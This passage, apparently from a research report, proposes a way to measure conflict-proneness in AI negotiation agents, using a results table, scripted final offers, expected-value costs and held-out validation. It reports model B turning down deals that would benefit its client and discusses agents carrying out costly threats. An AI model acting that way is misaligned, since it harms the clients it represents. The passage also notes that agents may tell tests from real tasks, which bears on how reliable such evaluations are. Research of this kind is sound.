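| Help | Instruction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Client's interests only | 20% | 20% |
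| Full | Client's interests only | 2% | 18% |
| Full | Maximise the client's payoff | 3% | 30% |
| Full | Take any deal better than none | 1% | 3% |

Models A and B look identical in an ordinary test, but model A had trouble finding deals, while model B passed up available deals without being told to be tough. Model B was able to accept such deals, since it did so when told to.

Model B might still have been gambling on a better offer. To rule this out, some disputes would end with a scripted partner making a last offer that the rules did not allow it to improve. If a seller who needs at least 60 refuses 66 at that point, it gives up a certain gain of 6. It might refuse because it considers 66 unfair, so the partner would sometimes offer 70, which splits the gain equally. When the partner could still improve its offer, the agent would have to estimate the chance of a better one before deciding.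 A seller that estimates a 20% chance of getting 70, and otherwise expects no deal, has an expected gain of 2 from refusing 66 and a gain of 6 from accepting it, so by its own estimate it gives up 4 by refusing.

These costs would form the measure of conflict-proneness, alongside a separate count of cases where an agent carried out a threat at a cost to itself after the threat could no longer change the outcome. Counting only refusals would reward an agent that gives in to everything. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how to avoid this by setting a suitable range for the propensity on each test item, so that neither more nor less is always better. An agent would then need to be firm in disputes with no available deal and flexible when it receives a good final offer.

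The researchers would repeat all of these tests with different wordings, payoff units, turn limits and partners. They would also place some disputes inside longer office tasks that look less like tests. In other disputes, losses would reduce the agent's budget for later work. Neither step would guarantee that an agent took the situation as real.

Before looking at the results, researchers would set aside half of the variations and a group of disputes involving threats. If model B refused more good deals than model A in one half but not in the other, the test would have failed to find a stable disposition. It would also have failed if its scores predicted the outcomes of the threat disputes no better than the ability results alone.
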